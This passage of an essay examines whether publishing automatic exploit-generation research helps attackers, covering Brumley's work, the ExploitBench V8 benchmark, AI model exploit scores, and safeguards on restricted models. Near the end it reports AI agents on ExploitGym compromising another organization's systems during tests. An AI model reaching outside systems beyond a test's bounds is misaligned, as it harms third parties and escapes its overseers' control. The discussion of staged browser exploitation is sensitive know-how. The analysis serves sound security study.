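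Bratus, Arce and colleagues (2014) defended publication on broader grounds in *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering Textbooks*. They argued that researchers discover through exploits what a system can be made to do against its designers' wishes, and that no field can develop "without free exchange of its artifacts". They feared that new laws would repeat the mistake of the 1990s, when US export restrictions on encryption, in their view, left the internet's basic technology without encryption. Their argument supports releasing Brumley's tools and exploits as strongly as publishing his papers, but his group kept most of the tools and exploits private.

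### What the group held back

The group says little about its restraint, but the 2014 article remarks that the acpi_listen exploit would do little damage, which implies that the group would not have printed a more harmful one. It was less careful about revealing where other flaws were. The same article names four programs in which Mayhem had just found zero-days, and for ezstream it gives the type of flaw. It does not mention whether the maintainers had been told or had fixed the bugs. A skilled reader would have known where to look, but would still have had to find the flaw and write the exploit.

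In their 2011 paper, Avgerinos and colleagues referred readers to the project's website for the full algorithms and a complete explanation of each exploit, but the preserved project page links to neither. The group never published a rule for what it would release.

### Teaching students to attack

Brumley defended teaching people to attack in much the same way as he defended automating attacks. In *Beating Them at Their Own Game*, an article in Carnegie Mellon's community newspaper, Burns (2015) quoted him as saying that students must learn to identify vulnerabilities "before the bad guys" and to show that these can be exploited. He said "our war is with insecure computers and programs," not with hackers. He had helped create picoCTF, a contest in which school students break into programs designed for the purpose, and said it had reached about 10,000 high school students the previous year.

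He returned to the subject in 2018, arguing that "hacker" does not mean "criminal". He wrote that Loki had reported the browser flaws he found to the companies, whose updates then protected millions of people.

This is a reasonable defense of teaching, since defenders need to understand attacks and a practice contest gives students a legal place to learn. It applies less well to software. Loki had skill and chose to report what he found, but anyone can run a copied exploit generator, whatever their intentions. Sean Heelan's criticism of AEG partly supports Brumley. If, as Heelan said, a beginner could learn to write the same exploits in a couple of days, releasing AEG would have added little to what an ordinary training course already taught, although this defense gets weaker as the tools improve.

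### ExploitBench and Bugcrowd, 2026

Brumley now works at both Carnegie Mellon and Bugcrowd, a company that organizes rewards for people who report security flaws. In May 2026 he and Seunghyun Lee released ExploitBench, which measures how far AI models can get in exploiting known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Writing for Bugcrowd, he said people kept asking him about Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that was not publicly available. Some articles said it meant the end of human application security and others called it overhyped. He preferred to "gather data, not make hype". This repeats the 2008 argument that defenders need to know what attackers can do, but this time he was measuring other people's systems instead of building his own.

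Brumley also released much more than before. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) made all the code and test environments open source and included the transcripts of every public model's attempts. It left out the transcripts for Mythos, which produced nearly all of the complete exploits, and does not explain why. The reason may be the agreement with Anthropic that gave Lee and Brumley access to Mythos, or they may have thought the exploits too dangerous. The paper's appendix for justifying withheld material still contains the conference's instructions instead of an answer.

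In a separate ethics statement, Lee and Brumley admit that security research is "often inherently dual-use". They write that they asked models for exploits to show where attackers might succeed, and that their overall aim was measurement. They used only old bugs with available patches, and checked as well as they could that the models had not produced new zero-days. They also kept the tests in isolated environments on a separate system, the sort of precaution EFF had called for in 2016.

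Brumley explained in his 2008 paper why the availability of a patch is less reassuring than it sounds. These bugs are old enough that most people have probably updated Chrome by now, but V8 also runs inside many other programs, some of which may be slower to update.

The ethics statement also leaves out a possible misuse of a feature that Lee and Brumley present elsewhere in the paper as an advantage. Their automatic scoring suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and receives a reward when it succeeds, and they note that the same setup can be used for both testing and training. Since the setup is public, anyone with enough computing power could use it to train a model to attack V8. Lee and Brumley also describe a defensive use, ranking bug reports by how far a model can exploit them. This improves on the old yes-or-no test, but it is an argument for generating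 exploits, not for giving everyone the means to train a better attacker.

Bugcrowd sells AI developers that kind of training, using practice environments built from real vulnerable software. In them, models learn to find bugs, trigger them, hijack the program, patch it and check new code for flaws. Brumley connects the training to the benchmark in his post: "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." The ethics statement discloses that Anthropic provided free use of its models and had no part in the analysis. It does not mention Bugcrowd's training business, although the title page gives Brumley's affiliation.

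Brumley therefore has a commercial reason to persuade AI companies that exploitation is an important skill and that most models have room to improve. He had a similar interest earlier, through Carnegie Mellon's patent application and ForAllSecure. This does not make his arguments wrong, and outsiders can rerun the benchmark on any public model. But his commercial interest is a reason to trust the paper over the promotion. According to his Bugcrowd post, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got past V8's main internal barrier on about half of the bugs and took full control on two. The paper reports that it got past the barrier on two of 41 bugs and took full control on one. With extra prompting, the model gained some control of memory inside the barrier on about half of the bugs, so Brumley may have confused the two results.

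The training business is also harder to justify with his original argument. Teaching a model to hijack programs could help developers judge which bugs are serious, as he has argued since 2008. But the AI company then decides who may use the model and for what. Brumley discusses no limits on that use in the paper or the post, and without them he cannot show that defenders will benefit more than attackers.

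## What the evidence shows about who gains

Whether exploit generators favor attackers depends largely on whether the tools can break important software and how fast defenders can fix it. The question of whether Brumley's group should have published its methods also depends on whether attackers would have had such tools anyway.

The best evidence on the tools' power dates from 2026 and concerns AI language models, which work differently from Brumley's systems. A language model reads the program, writes an attack, runs it and revises it after each failure, whereas Brumley's systems solved a list of conditions. The models' successes can test old predictions about automatic exploit generation, but they cannot show whether Brumley's papers did harm or good.

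### Exploiting important software

In 2014, Brumley's group wrote that the bugs in large applications such as browsers were too deep for its systems. ExploitBench tests how far machines have come since then, at least with known bugs. Lee and Brumley chose 41 bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and left all of V8's normal defenses on. Google runs a contest that pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each bug.

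The model receives V8's source code, a debugger and the patch for the bug, so it does not have to find the flaw. It then has 300 turns, each made up of some reasoning and one action, to get as far as it can. The benchmark scores 16 steps in five groups:

- running the code that the patch changed;
- triggering the bug, for instance by crashing the program;
- gaining control of memory inside V8's sandbox, the region where the engine keeps a webpage's objects;
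- reading or changing memory outside the sandbox;
- hijacking the program and running code of the attacker's choice.

A program checks every step automatically. To test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the program puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit can return it. For the last step, the exploit must change the name of V8's main thread to a random string, something JavaScript has no command for. Each step has to work three times with memory arranged differently, so a model cannot simply copy an old exploit with its memory addresses. In the main test, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none of them earned credit.

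The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each of four models took to each stage in the main test, counting the best of three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

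Five other public models did worse. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code. It did so on one bug, in a run that cost $17.80, and only when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

In May 2026, Halvar Flake's old objection still applied to the public models, which could often trigger a bug but could hardly ever use it to take control of the machine. Mythos could do so on almost half of the bugs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one bug for which the known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos exploited it using a more reliable approach that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed but dismissed as too complex.

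Mythos cost $204 per attempt on average. Three attempts on each of the 41 bugs would cost about $25,000, or $1,400 per bug exploited. That per-bug cost is far more than the $21 Brumley reported for a Debian exploit in 2018, but V8 is a much harder target, and the cost is still well below Google's reward.

Running code inside V8 is roughly like controlling one browser tab. An attacker would normally need another flaw to reach the rest of the machine, so the result does not mean that Mythos could take over 18 out of 41 computers. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits could evade security software or work on a version of V8 that the attacker had not identified.

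Accounts also conflict on who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that they conducted all the experiments themselves. But Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say the company ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Outsiders could not rerun a private model to check. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that Mythos was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though its evidence included ExploitBench and Anthropic's own tests.

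### Later ExploitBench scores

Several later reports put the number of bugs Mythos exploited at 21 instead of 18. Lee and Brumley also ran a version of the test in which the software prompted a model to continue if it stalled or stopped early. Mythos exploited 16 bugs in that version, and Cheng and colleagues get 21 by counting every bug it exploited in either version. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* attributes the 21 to a version with "human hints", but the prompts were automatic. The public leaderboard also lists two bugs for GPT-5.5, while the paper lists one. Cheng and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 needed a proprietary tool for both bugs, but do not explain why the two counts differ.

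According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard's percentages show the average share of the 16 steps that a model completed, not the share of bugs it fully exploited. In the main test, Mythos averaged 9.55 steps, or 60%, but ran arbitrary code on only 44% of the bugs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had scored 100% by September 2026. On either measure, that score means full control on all 41 bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70%. Lee and Brumley had predicted that public models would catch up with Mythos. A model intended for public release passed Mythos in less than four months, though OpenAI ran this test without the public version's safeguards.

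A model may have learned about old bugs in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39% on these. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limit on turns. Some of the new flaws may not allow full control, so Astra's drop from 100% does not show how much it had relied on knowledge of old bugs from training. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks.

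OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stronger result against a well-defended browser, in which Astra found new flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two companies may have tested different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Either way, the size limit that Brumley's group described in 2014 no longer protects browsers.

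Other kinds of software are vulnerable too. ExploitGym, a separate benchmark, contains 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel, and many other programs. With two hours per flaw and some defenses turned off, Mythos exploited 157 of the flaws in the intended way, compared with 15 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Astra later reached 42.4% without a time limit.

### Heelan's change of mind

Sean Heelan, who in 2010 dismissed AEG's bugs as "low hanging", now takes automation much more seriously. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), he describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and asking them to exploit it against various combinations of defenses. They produced more than 40 exploits and solved most of the tasks in under an hour.

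In the hardest task, the exploit had to write a file even though the defenses blocked the usual ways of doing so and Heelan had removed QuickJS's own file functions. GPT-5.2 solved it in a little over three hours, for about $50, by chaining seven function calls through code that runs when a program exits. Heelan had not seen this approach before, though he thought other exploit writers might know it.

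He wrote that the experiments "shifted my expectations" about what machines would automate and when. He now thinks people should prepare for a near future in which a group's ability to break into systems depends on how much computing it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. The new results come from a different technique, so they do not mean that he was wrong about AEG.

Heelan cautioned that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, a concern that ExploitBench partly addressed four months later. He also cautioned that the models had used known gaps in the defenses instead of finding new ways to break them. He was "almost certain" that the same models could produce working exploits for a huge number of routers, cameras and similar devices in less than a week of work. He did not report testing this, but these are the devices that EFF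 worried about.

### Fixing flaws before attackers use them

Brumley warned in 2008 that patches help attackers write exploits. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a much harder test of the same idea. Given 18 security patches for Firefox, Mythos built eight exploits that ran the attacker's code. Anthropic counted an exploit only if it read a secret file that the browser should have protected, and the exploit also had to fail on the patched version. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mythos also crashed Windows with 18 of 21 bugs in the system's core and wrote eight Windows exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours.

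Errata Security believed in 2008 that people already exploited major patches by hand within a day, so the speed alone is not new. But a skilled person can work on only a few patches at a time, while an attacker with enough money and access to a model could try every new patch at once. Gunter Ollmann had doubted that criminals would pay experts to build and maintain a tool like Brumley's, but an AI company has already done much of that work for anyone using its general-purpose model.

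Defenders cannot speed up as easily. Axios notes that most attacks already use known flaws that companies have not patched. Companies are slow to patch, it says, because they have to test each patch and often shut systems down to install it.

AI companies try to give defenders a head start by restricting their strongest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse, while organizations must apply for Mythos. The public version of OpenAI's Astra reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write exploits. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help.

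The head start may also be short. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months. Defenders can use that time to patch ordinary computers, but it does little to protect devices that nobody can update.

### Whether silence would have stopped attackers

Heelan built his system more than a year before AEG appeared, which is the best evidence that others could have built an exploit generator without Brumley's group. This evidence is imperfect because Brumley and colleagues had already published their patch-based method in 2008.

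In 2012, a Taiwanese group published CRAX, another automatic exploit generator, and tested it on the programs used to test AEG. Keeping AEG's code private had not stopped others from building something similar, but the AEG paper had helped them by providing test programs and results to compare with. CRAX doesn't show how long the group would have needed without Brumley's papers.

There is no documented case of criminals using AEG, Q or Mayhem. This is weak evidence that the research was harmless. Brumley's group kept its code private, so criminals would have had to rebuild the systems, and investigators usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote an exploit found in an attack. The lack of cases does count against the AEG paper's claim about untrained attackers. If untrained attackers had started producing large numbers of zero-days with such tools after 2011, security companies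 would probably have noticed.

Keeping a tool private does not guarantee that it stays contained. In 2016, EFF asked what would happen if such a tool escaped. In 2026, AI models reached real outside systems during several security tests. In one of those tests, according to OpenAI, agents working on ExploitGym compromised another organization's systems.

Published research may have helped attackers by serving as training material for AI models that write exploits, a possibility nobody discussed in 2010. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an April 2026 post on a security blog, argues that models learned this skill from research papers, conference talks and write-ups of hacking contests. Lee and Brumley similarly observed that the models seemed to recall general techniques from their training rather than copy particular exploits.

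Brumley's papers may have been part of that training, but nobody has measured what they contributed. Their contribution was probably small, because exploiting V8 requires forging JavaScript objects and escaping a sandbox, which has little to do with the simple overflows that AEG handled. If Brumley's group had published nothing, the models could still have learned these techniques from people who write browser exploits by hand.
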